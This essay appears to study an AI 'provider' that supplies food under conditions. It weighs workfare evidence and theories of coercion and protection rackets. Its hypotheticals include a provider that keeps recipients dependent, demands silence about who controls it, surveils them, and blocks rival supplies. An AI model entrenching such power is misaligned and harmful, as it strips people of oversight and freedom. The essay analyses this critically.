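Rawls requires society to make useful work available, and so do Gutmann and Thompson. A provider would not meet this condition by inventing tasks, because a task that exists only so that someone can perform it is not a contribution to anybody. If a few good jobs remain and many people want them, Van Parijs's argument becomes stronger, because a person who doesn't apply leaves a scarce job to someone who does.

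If the AI had interests, people could again be accused of exploitation, because they would be living on its labour and giving nothing back, as Lazy lives on Crazy's. Whether any AI has interests is unsettled. If one did, reciprocity would require people to give it something it wanted or stop living on its labour. Assigned activities would help only if they were useful to the AI.

### Whether people started with fair shares

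Mead's argument does not need a just starting point, but White's does, and so does any judgement about who is taking advantage of whom. In *Unconditional welfare benefits and the principle of reciprocity*, Segall (2005) denies that reciprocity requires people to work at all, because what it requires depends on which theory of distributive justice is correct. *Justice, Work, and the Ghetto Poor* (2012) applies this idea to poor black neighbourhoods in American cities. It argues that even if there is a duty to work, residents who refused jobs and lived on public money would not wrong their fellow citizens, because the duty depends on whether background conditions are just.

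An economy in which a few companies own nearly all the productive machinery would have difficulty passing White's test, and Widerquist would say it had failed. In *Reciprocity and UBI*, part of a later series against mandatory participation, Widerquist applies to property owners the complaint that a basic income gives people something for nothing. He argues that owners hold a government licence to keep everyone else away from the earth's resources and pay them no compensation.

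The proviso creates a difficulty for clause B even in a just society. If everyone received an equal stake in the machines at birth, they could live on the dividends, and shareholders don't have to work to keep their dividends. Some people would sell their stake, spend the money and need help later, and White could fairly ask something of them. But clause B applies to everyone who depends on the supply, and most of them never had a stake.

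### What remains of clause B

As long as employers need people and the jobs are real, White's argument can justify some form of clause B. The clause would have to bind owners as well as recipients, count care and earlier work, and excuse people who can't find anything useful to do. The woman who skips her shifts to nurse her father would keep her supply, because her nursing is worth more than the work she missed. A man of fifty who paid taxes for thirty years before a machine replaced him could draw on Goodin to say that he has already done his part.

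Who benefits from the required work also matters. Reciprocity is a duty to the people whose cooperation supports the recipient. If a company assigns work that serves only its own interests, the recipient is trading labor for support rather than fulfilling that duty, and the trade may or may not be fair.

Anthony Atkinson, a British economist, proposed a compromise called a participation income, which people could qualify for through education, care or approved voluntary work as well as paid jobs. Barry thought it would need an enormous bureaucracy with arbitrary powers of monitoring. AI could make monitoring cheap enough for a provider to check how every recipient spends every hour, which weakens his objection about expense but strengthens the one about intrusion.

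A better argument for compulsory activity is that people may need to keep skills they no longer use. If the AI failed or had to be switched off, people would have to run the farms and hospitals themselves. People who understand such work are also better able to notice when a machine is doing it badly. A country could reasonably require everyone to train for this, as some countries require military service. But the public should choose the training, because a provider that wanted recipients to stay dependent would not teach them these skills. The country could fine people who refused, in proportion to their means, without cutting off anyone's food.

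### Activity for the recipient's own good

Mead's claim that obligations help the people who bear them is the argument for workfare that automation weakens least. Many people who lose their jobs also lose their routine, the company of others and their sense of being useful, and money alone doesn't replace these things. A person may know that she would be happier with somewhere to go in the morning and still stay home. If a requirement got her out of the house, she might be grateful for it later, whether or not anyone needed what she did.

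This way of thinking is much older than workfare. *Social Welfare, Human Dignity, and the Puzzle of What We Owe Each Other* (Wax, 2003) recounts historian Joel Schwartz's finding that American reformers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries made the moral improvement of the poor a central aim. They attacked laziness, drink and careless spending largely because these habits made people depend on charity or the state. That reason fails when nearly everyone depends on the guaranteed minimum, since no amount of hard work would make them self-supporting.

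The usual objection to paternalism is that an adult should decide for herself what is good for her. Germany's Constitutional Court has accepted a version of this and denies that the state may use benefit conditions to "better" people. Defenders of paternalism can answer that everyone sometimes acts against their own considered wishes, and that a rule can help. Some people do want such a rule, and they could sign up for a programme and agree to forfeit a small deposit if they stopped attending. This would not require threatening people who had never asked for such a rule.

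Clause B also has a problem whatever one thinks of paternalism in general. Losing the whole supply, which is its penalty, harms a person far more than idleness does. The threat can be good for her only if it works, and it is most likely to fail with people who are ill, confused or caring for someone else. Even if sanctions had a good record of moving people into jobs, we could infer little from that about a world without jobs to move them into. Much of the satisfaction of work also comes from other people needing it, so a woman who knows that her twenty hours exist to keep her busy may learn mainly that nobody needs her.

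In *Kant on Being a Useful Member of the World and Universal Basic Income*, Sticker accepts that people have a duty to be useful to others, but regards it as an ethical duty. He argues that an unconditional income enables them to fulfil it better than conditional welfare does. Someone with a secure income can look after a neighbour, or spend a year learning to teach, without first checking whether it meets a welfare requirement. A provider that cared about its recipients' well-being could fund workshops, choirs and clinics where they might be useful, and still provide the guaranteed minimum to those who stayed at home.

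## What have work conditions and benefit cuts done in practice?

Clause B would cut off anyone who failed to complete twenty hours a week of assigned activities. In June 2018, Arkansas introduced a similar rule for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to spend twenty hours a week on work or activities such as training and community service, unless they were exempt, and they had to report online every month. By April 2019, when a federal judge halted the policy, 18,000 people had lost their coverage, most of whom had never filed a report.

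Benjamin Sommers, a health economist at Harvard, led the main evaluations. The first covered six months and found that people lost insurance while employment stayed the same, according to a summary by the American Hospital Association (2019). Officials objected that employment would take longer to change, and that many people who lost Medicaid might later get private insurance. In *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested these objections with another survey in late 2019. Over three rounds, they interviewed 8,661 low-income adults in Arkansas and three nearby states.

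The estimate starts with the change among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 and subtracts the change among younger and older Arkansans, whom the rule did not cover. It then subtracts the same difference between age groups in the other states. The remainder is the effect of the rule, unless something else happened to that age group in Arkansas alone.

| Arkansans aged 30 to 49 | 2016, before the rule | 2018, under the rule | 2019, after the court order |
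|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by Medicaid or a marketplace plan | 70.5% | 63.7% | 66.1% |
| Uninsured | 10.5% | 14.6% | 12.5% |

Relative to the comparison groups, the rule reduced coverage by 13.2 percentage points and raised the share of people without insurance by 7.1 points. It had no significant effect on employment, hours worked or other qualifying activities.

More than 95% of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Even if everyone else had lost coverage, they would account for less than 5 points of the estimated 13.2-point drop in coverage. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the people who lost coverage met the requirement or should have been exempt.

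Only 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey, and some may have exaggerated how much they worked. But *The impact of Arkansas Medicaid work requirements on coverage and employment* (2025), which used national survey data, also found a rise in the uninsured share and no significant change in employment. The rise was smaller, at 4.4 percentage points, and was concentrated among people below the poverty line.

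The 95% figure also limits what we can learn from Arkansas about incentives. With so few people breaking the rule, even a threat that worked on all of them would have raised compliance by less than five points, and a survey could easily miss a smaller change. So we can't conclude from Arkansas that threats never get people into work, but the state did put a large group at risk to change the behaviour of a small one.

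Of the Arkansans in the age group who had lost coverage in the previous year, half had serious trouble paying medical debts, 56% had delayed care because of its cost, and 64% had delayed taking medicine. All three problems were less common among people who had stayed on Medicaid, though Sommers and colleagues could not tell which losses the work rule had caused. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours work requirements, cites randomised trials to question whether insurance does much for health. Paragon may be right about average health, but its objection doesn't address medical debt.

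### Sanctions in Britain

In Britain, claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can be sanctioned, losing part of their payment, for missing an appointment or not looking for work as instructed. Webster (2025) counts 116,536 people serving a sanction in November 2024. Of these, 6,656 were in groups that officials cannot sanction, so their sanctions had presumably begun while they were in another group.

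The Welfare Conditionality project's *Final findings* (2018) draw on five years of research by six universities. The researchers interviewed 52 policy stakeholders, ran 27 focus groups with practitioners and spoke to 481 users of welfare services in England and Scotland, 339 of them repeatedly. According to Dwyer (2018), sanctions did little to motivate people to prepare for, look for or take work. Some people became destitute or turned to crime to survive, and some stopped dealing with the benefits system. Others complied in ways that did them no good, for example by applying for jobs they had no chance of getting.

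The Welfare Conditionality project reports that many of the people interviewed supported the principle of linking rights to responsibilities but thought officials often applied it badly. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have found jobs under a gentler system. It is better evidence of what people do after a sanction, and why.

After MPs asked for an evaluation in 2018, the UK government agreed to use its own records to study how a sanction affects a person's chance of finding work and later earnings, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023). Officials completed a draft in August 2020 but withheld it until freedom-of-information law forced its release in April 2023, Markson (2023) reports in *Long-suppressed DWP report shows benefits sanctions 'slow progress into work'*.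 The draft found that, on average, sanctioned claimants moved into payroll jobs more slowly than other claimants and earned less once employed.

Sanctioned claimants' Universal Credit claims were about 8% shorter. But most of those with shortened claims did not move into paid employment, according to *Newly published secret sanctions report shows sanctions don’t work*, an account of the draft by the campaigning website Benefits and Work. Sanctions would therefore look successful to a government that counted only the people leaving benefits.

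The study has two limitations. Officials don't sanction people at random, and those they sanction may have been less likely to find work to begin with, for reasons that official records don't capture. The comparison also leaves out "the wider role of a sanction", a phrase from a passage of the draft that Williams, a welfare rights adviser, posted online. Claimants who have never been sanctioned still know they could be, and if that makes them search harder, the threat may raise employment overall even while each sanction harms the person who receives it. Comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned claimants can't detect this effect, because both groups face the threat.

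In November 2025, the Bishop of Leicester asked the government for any recent assessment of whether sanctions help people into lasting work. The minister referred him to the 2023 draft (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Leicester asks about benefit sanctions*, 2025).

### Where sanctions have led to jobs

Studies elsewhere do find that sanctions get people back to work sooner. IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, reviewed the German evidence on the basic benefit for jobseekers. Several studies found that sanctions raised the rate at which people entered work, although two also found that those people ended up in worse jobs. The National Audit Office's *Audit insights* (2017) similarly concludes from research outside the UK that sanctions speed up the move from benefits into work, but that the effect can be short-lived and sanctions can lead to lower wages.

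In the Swiss study *How effective are unemployment benefit sanctions?* (2013), Arni, Lalive and van Ours used official records to follow unemployed people who were warned of a benefit cut, some of whom later had their benefits cut. Both warnings and cuts made people find jobs faster, but also made more people leave the labour force. The jobs people found after either one paid less than other people's, and those found after a cut, but not after a warning alone, also ended sooner. The lower pay outweighed the gain from starting work earlier, so sanctioned people earned less overall.

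Someone who can't pay next month's rent will probably take the first job she is offered, even if more time would let her wait for one that suits her. Governments may still think the poorer match worthwhile, since they save on benefits and the vacancy gets filled.

The German HartzPlus study followed nearly 600 benefit recipients for three years (Tobsch, Holtmann and colleagues, 2022, *Die Auswirkungen von Hartz-IV-Sanktionen*). The campaign group Sanktionsfrei, which commissioned the research, promised to reimburse one group for any money they lost to sanctions, but not the control group. If fear of losing money kept people looking for work, the protected group should have become less cooperative. The study concluded that sanctions intimidated people without bringing them closer to a job.

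The design was clever, but the result is weaker than it looks. Sanktionsfrei opposes sanctions, and people who sign up for such a study may differ from other recipients. Germany's Constitutional Court also restricted sanctions in November 2019, and job centres imposed far fewer during the pandemic, so the control group had less to fear than the researchers had planned for. Reimbursement also doesn't remove the warning letters and compulsory meetings, which may be part of what frightens people.

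### A condition that worked, and whom it left out

Some conditions change behaviour as their designers hoped. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) describes an experiment in the Zomba district of Malawi. For two years, the households of some teenage girls and young women received monthly payments only if the girl attended school regularly. Other households received the money unconditionally, and a control group received nothing.

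The condition improved schooling. Unconditional money also kept some girls from dropping out, but its effect was only 43% as large, and girls under the condition did better on tests of English reading. Unconditional money did more to reduce marriage and pregnancy. Girls who received it were 44% less likely than the control group to have married by the end of the two years and 27% less likely to have been pregnant. Neither rate changed much in the conditional group.

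The difference came from the girls who left school. Those in the conditional group lost their payments just as early marriage was becoming one of their few ways to get support. Girls in the unconditional group kept the money, so they could wait to marry. In a later follow-up, Baird, McIntosh and Özler found that this benefit faded soon after the payments stopped, which suggests that the money had protected them.

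A condition can therefore raise average school attendance more than an unconditional payment would, while giving less protection to those who drop out. A guaranteed minimum exists mainly to protect people, and those who fail a condition are often those who most need protection. The Malawian girls who failed their condition lost a supplement to what their households already had, whereas anyone who fails clause B loses all her food.

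### The American rules of 2025

In July 2025, President Trump signed a law that extends work requirements to Medicaid across much of the United States. From 1 January 2027, certain adults aged 19 to 64 must do 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or earn a specified monthly amount, unless they qualify for an exclusion. The Washington Times (2026) reported that if a state can't verify that someone has complied, it must send them a notice and allow 30 days for a reply.

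Some states introduced Medicaid work requirements early. Nebraska applied them to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing enrollees from 1 July. Montana began checking compliance on 1 July but removed nobody until October, and Iowa planned to begin on 1 December, according to CBS News. By 3 December three states were enforcing the requirements, Marketplace reported in *Montana enacted Medicaid work requirements in October. Here's how it's going* (2026).

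Nebraska published the first figures on its Medicaid work reporting requirement in September. At least 1,090 people had lost coverage or had an application refused, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). Among enrollees who lost coverage at renewal, 92% had failed to provide information the state requested. The total could be higher, because the state refused another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason" and has not said how many had trouble with the new paperwork.

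The Georgetown centre opposes the policy, while Nebraska's health department told NPR, for *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), that the rollout "has been very successful", since 86% of affected applicants met the rule or qualified for an exclusion and 93% of existing enrollees kept their coverage. These results are better than critics had feared. But about 70,000 Nebraskans are subject to the requirement, so if 7% lost coverage in one round of renewals, that would be 4,900 people. Some would have lost it anyway because their income had risen or they had moved away.

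Some of the 92% may not have sent documents because they knew they didn't meet the work requirement. The Nebraska figures don't separate these people from those who met it but couldn't prove it, and they don't show whether anybody took a job because of the rule. Arkansas remains the better evidence on both points.

About 71,000 people were subject to Montana's Medicaid work requirement when checks began, but the state had no figures on lost coverage by early December. State officials had told lawmakers in September that the rollout was going well (Bolton, 2026, *State health officials say Medicaid work requirement rollout is going well*). According to Marketplace, some of the computer systems for identifying exempt people were still not running, and one letter to enrollees gave several deadlines but didn't list the documents to send. The state had asked for about 60 extra workers and at one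 point had hired half of them, but by the autumn only about a fifth remained.

On 13 November CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, let states wait until the end of June 2027 to remove anyone from Medicaid under the work requirements. States have until 11 December to decide whether to wait (Galewitz 2026, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). By 20 November four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to do so (Casolo 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, have promised to repeal the requirements, though Trump could veto a repeal.

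Forecasts of the national effect vary widely. CMS expects 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects that between 4.9 million and 10.1 million will lose it in 2028. A government brief, however, estimates that the requirements could reduce the number of people in poverty by 1.6 to 2.9 million. *Comments from Richard Besser, MD, on Medicaid Work Requirements Interim Final Rule* (2026) cites two former directors of the office that produced the brief, who say it rests on "completely unrealistic assumptions". The brief could be right only if the rules got many more people into work than they did in Arkansas.

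### What accurate administration would change

An AI that administered such rules accurately would prevent much of this harm. CMS already urges states to check their own data before asking anyone for documents. Nebraska renewed 2,449 people because they met the activity rule, and 97% of them had an income of at least $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. A state can often find such income in wage records without sending a letter. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that eighteen states planned to use new data sources to automate more of their checks.

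But this method depends on wages, and few people earn any in the country with the four clauses. The provider could instead record attendance at the activities it assigned. To excuse the woman who skips her shifts to nurse her father, it would need to know that he was ill and that she was caring for him. She could report this herself, but that would bring back the paperwork. Without it, the provider would need more surveillance to decide accurately, using medical records, cameras and messages.

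AI should also make mistakes by officials rarer. Eli McCreary, a Nebraskan with kidney cancer who could hardly walk, told NPR that a call-centre worker said he had lost his coverage because he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a scan and other tests. In Britain, advisers report people placed in the wrong group, and decisions vary considerably between offices even for similar claimants, as Lancaster University's *New evidence suggests welfare sanctions don’t help people into work* describes. An AI with complete records could avoid what happened to McCreary and treat similar claimants alike, but it could also apply a bad rule consistently. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, for example, spread people's yearly earnings evenly over every fortnight, so it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had reported their income correctly.

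Suppose 100,000 people live under a work condition and 95,000 of them comply. Human officials wrongly remove 8% of those who comply, or 7,600 people, and catch 60% of the 5,000 who don't, or 3,000. An accurate AI wrongly removes 0.1% of those who comply, or 95 people, and catches all 5,000 who don't. The total losing support falls from 10,600 to 5,095, but the number who lose it for breaking the rule rises by two-thirds. Some of those 5,000 are idle by choice, but others are depressed, addicted or overwhelmed in ways that no exemption covers, and a lenient or overworked official might have let them through.

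The effect of the threat of sanctions on people who are never sanctioned would probably grow. Lone parents in the Welfare Conditionality project suffered "extreme anxiety" even when no sanction followed, according to passages quoted by The Canary, a campaigning news site. An accurate system would reassure people who feared a mistake, but not a mother who knows she will miss a shift whenever her child is ill, because she could no longer hope that nobody would notice. Where a threat does motivate people, as it did in Switzerland, the certainty of being caught should make it more effective. A provider could use the same certainty to enforce clauses C and D.

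Simpler procedures would keep some people from dropping out, but others leave because they resent the supervision or can't bear the risk of failing. Closer monitoring could drive more of them away. British claimants who disappear from the records may live on a partner's wages, savings or cash work. In a country where nobody but the AI offered comparable support, people who withdrew would depend on relatives and friends, who would be sharing rations they could lose themselves.

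## When does a conditional guarantee become a protection racket?

People who would go hungry without the provider will probably accept all four clauses, but their need alone doesn't make the provider a racketeer. A patient with a burst appendix has no tolerable alternative to surgery, yet nobody thinks the surgeon coerces her by charging the usual fee. A robber who makes his victim choose between her money and her life does coerce her. Most philosophers who try to explain the difference begin by distinguishing threats from offers.

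### Threats, offers and throffers

The philosopher Robert Nozick started the modern debate with his essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he held that one person coerces another if he credibly announces that he will make some action worse for her, does so to keep her from choosing it, and she avoids it at least partly for that reason. But a shopkeeper who gives bread only to people who pay also attaches a worse outcome to not paying. Nozick used a baseline to distinguish the shopkeeper's offer from a robber's threat. Refusing a threat leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer doesn't.

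However, the baseline could be what the recipient expects or what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, because refusing only brings the usual beating. But it is a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, so he concludes that the owner is threatening the slave.

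Another of Nozick's cases is closer to a guaranteed minimum. In the version in *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981), a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day also demands that the addict do something unpleasant. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so Nozick treats the demand as a threat. If he is right, it's possible to threaten people with the loss of something they had no right to. A provider that never had a duty to feed people could still threaten them by adding conditions to a supply they had come to expect.

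The political philosopher Hillel Steiner coined the word "throffer" in the 1970s for a proposal that combines a threat and an offer, such as "take this money for your shop, or we'll burn it down". He compares how the recipient fares if she complies or refuses with how she would have fared without the proposal. An offer leaves her better off if she complies and no worse off if she refuses. A threat leaves her worse off either way. A throffer leaves her better off if she complies and worse off if she refuses.

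The household in the earlier example could earn 10 a week after automation. The supply was worth 90 to the household with all its conditions and would have been worth 130 without them. In the last row below, the provider has eased the clauses, reducing their burden on the household from 30 to 10.

| Baseline | Value of the baseline | If it complies | If it refuses | Kind of proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
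| No supply yet | 10 | 90 | 10 | Offer |
| An unconditional supply already running | 130 | 90 | 10 | Threat |
| Life before automation | 100 | 90 | 10 | Threat |
| Life before automation, with lighter clauses | 100 | 110 | 10 | Throffer |

The first two rows use Steiner's baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. The other two compare the proposal with the household's old life. Refusing leaves the household with 10 in every row, so the rows differ mostly because of the choice of baseline.

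In *Coercive Offers*, Stevens (1988) gives counterexamples to Steiner's formula. In one, a man tells a farmer to trade her cow for a handful of beans or die. This looks like a throffer, yet she would rather have heard no proposal than trade or die. Stevens therefore compares the outcome of each action under the proposal with what the same action would have led to without it.

He also argues that the label makes no moral difference. Suppose a highwayman points a gun at a traveller and demands her money or her life. Another first tells her that he will kill her whatever she does, and later gives her the same choice. By then the choice is an offer, and she is glad to get it, but he has behaved no better than the first man. A provider could do something similar by announcing in January that it would stop supplying everyone in June, then offering in May to continue for anyone who accepted the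 four clauses.

### One sentence under two histories

Suppose the provider tells people in two countries that it will stop supplying them unless they comply. In the first, years of drought that the provider did nothing to cause had ruined the farms before it arrived. In the second, the provider's own machines undersold every farm and workshop until people had nothing left to sell. People in both countries are equally poor.

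If we consider only what people expected just before the proposal, these histories make no difference. The provider's first proposal is an offer in both countries, because people had no supply to lose. Once they have lived on an unconditional supply for some years, adding the clauses is a threat in both. Oddly, by this standard a provider could avoid making a threat by imposing its harshest terms on the first day.

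Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) instead focuses on people's rights, using two tests described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate her rights. The threat coerces her if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Hungry people clearly have no reasonable choice, so whether a conditional guarantee coerces them depends on what they have a right to.

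If everyone has a right to subsistence that the provider must respect, the provider is making a threat in both countries. If people have only a right not to be harmed, it is making an offer in the drought country. In the displaced country, the answer depends on whether underselling people violates their rights. Ordinarily it doesn't, since a baker who loses her customers to a better baker has no claim against him. Nozick later argued that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everybody else acted within their rights. A provider that had ruined a million people through fair competition could use the same argument.

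There are still good reasons to include morality in the definition. Kiener's *Coercion* contrasts an employer who threatens to fire a worker unless she does her job with one who threatens to fire her unless she has sex with him. Only the second seems coercive, and a baseline of rights explains why. Some versions of this approach also cover blackmail, where a person may be free to report a crime but does wrong by demanding a favour for keeping quiet. Similarly, a provider might have been free never to start supplying food, but still do wrong by making the supply depend on residents' silence about who should run it. Asking residents to register is easier to defend, because the provider needs to know where to send the food.

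Zimmerman objects to defining coercion in terms of rights. People who argue over whether factory owners coerce their workers think they are arguing about freedom, he says, but under such a definition they must first settle who has which rights, and calling the result coercion then adds nothing. He instead calls an offer coercive when the recipient would strongly prefer another feasible situation to her present one and the proposer prevents her from having it.

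He illustrates this with an island that has two factories. The owner of one kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach, and the next day offers him a miserable job as an alternative to starving. The owner of the other, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches him first and offers an equally bad job. Zimmerman thinks that both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. The provider in the drought country resembles the second owner, because its terms may be grossly unfair but it did not cause the need that makes people accept them.

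The displaced country is harder to judge. Zimmerman discusses the workers who crowded into the mills of eighteenth-century Europe after landowners enclosed the common land. He would call the wage bargain coercive as long as there were viable villages to go back to and capitalists prevented people from returning. Later, factories may have made some workers better off than village life could have, so their bargain would not be coercive by comparison with the village. Similarly, displaced people could complain of coercion if their old farms could still support them and the provider kept them off the land.

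If the machines have made those farms hopeless, the better alternative would have to be something new, such as a share in the machines. But it is unclear whether refusing people a share counts as preventing them from having one. Zimmerman leaves a similar question open about a group in Youngstown, Ohio, that tried to buy a steel plant its owner was abandoning. A study had found the project viable, but the group could not raise the capital.

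Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies automate at once. Without one company's machines, its rivals would have automated the jobs anyway, and the household would still earn 10. On this comparison, each of ten companies could truthfully say that it had made nobody poorer, even though together they had impoverished the country. Without any automation, the household would earn 100. Zimmerman allows this broader comparison when we have some idea of what a world without automation would be like.

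Clause D affects the judgement in both countries. If a provider arrived as an innocent rescuer and then used the food supply to stop towns from building an alternative, it would be keeping people from a better position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who keeps workers on an island by preventing them from building boats.

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, argued that an offer can be coercive even if the proposer neither caused the recipient's troubles nor keeps her in them. In his best-known case, a millionaire offers to pay for treatment that would save a poor woman's child, on the condition that she has sex with him. He did not make the child ill, but Feinberg considered the offer coercive because refusing it would be unbearable. One difficulty is that this reasoning could make any sufficiently tempting offer coercive. Even the surgeon's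 patient is under enormous pressure, though Feinberg can reply that a fair fee is much less unwelcome than what the millionaire demands.

The philosopher Joan McGregor looks at bargaining power. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if it takes advantage of the weaker party's dependence and of its own influence over whether something terrible happens to that party.

| Account | Drought country | Displaced country |
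|---|---|---|
| Steiner | An offer at first, and a threat once people expect the supply | The same |
| Wertheimer | A threat if people have a right to the supply | A threat if they have that right, or if displacing them violated another |
| Zimmerman | An offer, perhaps an exploitative one | Coercive if the provider blocks a feasible and better alternative |
| Feinberg | Coercive if the pressure is great enough | The same |
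| McGregor | Coercive if the provider takes advantage of people's dependence | The same |

All of these philosophers could object if a provider suddenly attached clause C to a supply that people relied on and had a right to. They disagree most about the first proposal in the drought country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement over coercive offers may be largely verbal, because the coercion in Zimmerman's cases lies in whatever keeps the recipient from a better position, rather than in the offer itself. It then makes sense to judge how people became dependent separately from whether the terms are fair, and the provider in the drought country is responsible only for its terms.

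A household might not be bound by clause C even if the provider exploited the household without coercing it. Zimmerman describes a passer-by who could easily save a drowning man but will do so only in return for the man's life savings. Zimmerman doesn't think the passer-by coerces the man, but he thinks the man's promise to pay probably has no more moral force than one made under duress.

### From one proposal to a standing arrangement

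A guaranteed minimum lasts for years, and the baseline can move in that time. Suppose people in the displaced country accept the four clauses. After twenty years, few of them know how to farm, the old workshops have closed, and clause D has kept anyone from building a replacement. The provider can now say truthfully that people would starve without it, so each renewal looks more generous than the last. Someone who judged each renewal separately would miss that the arrangement itself created people's dependence.

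Zimmerman discusses an extreme case in which a dictator takes away all his subjects' liberties and then returns them one by one as rewards for doing disagreeable tasks. Each reward makes the subjects better off than they were the day before, but it would be absurd to call the dictator generous, because he took the liberties away in the first place.

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, defines a racketeer as someone who "creates a threat and then charges for its reduction". He considers people legitimate protectors if they provide a shield that others need but have little control over whether the danger appears, especially if they charge no more than their competitors.

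Hunger complicates this definition because people can go hungry without anyone causing it. A baker who stops giving away bread has not caused his neighbours' hunger. But if he had first bought every field and mill in the valley, he would control whether they went hungry, and demanding obedience in return for bread would be a racket. The provider in the drought country could reach the same position by buying the land after the rains returned.

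### Bandits, princes and sovereigns

Tilly, an American sociologist and historian, was mainly interested in states. He thought the rulers who built European states resembled racketeers more than parties to a social contract. He argued that governments often provoke or invent the foreign dangers they protect people from, and that their own taxes and repression may threaten people's livelihoods more than any foreign army. He presented this as an analogy and admitted that the essay contained little evidence, though it grew out of his historical research, especially on France after 1600.

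His account of how rulers dealt with rivals is relevant to clause D. The Tudors broke up the private armies of the great English lords and razed their fortresses, and Louis XIII of France destroyed the castles of rebel nobles. A ruler who wanted to profit from selling protection had to remove competing protectors. Removing them also ended much private warfare, so someone could defend a monopoly on force as necessary for peace. A monopoly on food is harder to defend this way, because two suppliers can feed the same town without fighting.

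Tilly borrows a calculation from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince who can protect his subjects for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes, keeps 25 million as tribute. The size of the tribute depends on who controls the government. Citizens would want to keep both costs and tribute low, while a selfish monarch would make the tribute as large as possible. Managers would also seek a large tribute, and would pay themselves well.

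The provider requires some obedience in return for the supply, but we can still distinguish the conditions it needs to deliver the supply from those that are tribute. It may need people to register and to stay away from the machinery in its power stations. Requiring them to stay silent about who should own those power stations does not help supply electricity, so that condition is tribute.

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains why people might be better off under a bandit who stays. "Roving bandits" take whatever they find, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" takes over a territory and steals regularly through taxes. Because he will also take a share of next year's output, he has a reason to keep order and pay for public goods that make his subjects more productive. AcaWiki's summary of the article notes that he still takes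 a very large share, and takes more when he expects to rule for a shorter time.

Suppose the bandit taxes output at 40%. A road that costs him 30 and raises his subjects' output by 100 brings him 40, so he builds it. If his subjects produced nothing taxable, the same road would bring him nothing. A provider whose machines do all the work is in this second position, much like the AI in Mohseni's bargaining model that no longer needs human help. Olson's argument is therefore least reassuring for people whose labour has lost its value. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions the argument even for human rulers, because it treats the bandit as nearly a profit-maximiser, and Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits too.

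Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defence of trading obedience for protection in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people without a common ruler live in constant danger from one another, so it is rational for them to obey a sovereign who can protect them. Their obligation lasts as long as he can protect them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes also regarded promises made out of fear for one's life as valid unless a sovereign had forbidden them. This suggests that a household that accepted clause C in order to eat would have to keep its word.

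Hobbes is less useful to the provider than he first appears. His sovereign protects people mainly from other people, whereas clause C protects them from a decision by the provider itself. Hobbes also says a subject may disobey an order to go without food, medicine or anything else he needs to live. And if obedience is owed in return for protection, a provider that cuts off a disobedient household also ends that household's reason to obey.

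John Locke thought it would be foolish to escape the dangers of life without a government by accepting a ruler with unlimited power. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that a man is far worse off facing the arbitrary power of someone who commands a hundred thousand men than facing a hundred thousand separate men. Similarly, a poor man who must rely on many unreliable neighbours can try another when one refuses, but he has nowhere else to go if his only provider refuses him.

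### Having food and having a right to it

Suppose a provider's meals are good, its officials are polite, it never cuts anybody off, and nobody has tested clause C. Its recipients would still lack a guarantee. Henry Shue, an American philosopher, explains in *Basic Rights* (1980) that a right gives a person grounds to demand that society guarantee her actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. She may have the thing itself, which Shue calls the substance of the right, without having that guarantee.

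For example, one family gets its dinner from a generous king and another gets the same dinner under a law that a court will enforce. Only the second family has a right to the food in Shue's sense. Shue asks only for protection against ordinary and predictable dangers, not every imaginable disaster. For people who depend on a single provider, one of the most predictable dangers is that it will cut them off. A promise that the provider alone interprets and enforces does not protect them against that.

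Shue also calls subsistence a basic right, because he thinks people need it to enjoy any other right. A person cannot make much use of the right to vote if someone can starve her for voting the wrong way. *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (Yonehara, 2021) discusses critics, including the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who deny that any right is basic in this sense. Even if these critics are correct, receiving food as a favour differs from being owed it.

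The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her life arbitrarily, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as she likes all day, but she still has to watch his moods and keep him pleased, and she cannot object if he changes his mind. People who live on a guaranteed minimum might behave the same way towards a provider that had never punished anybody.

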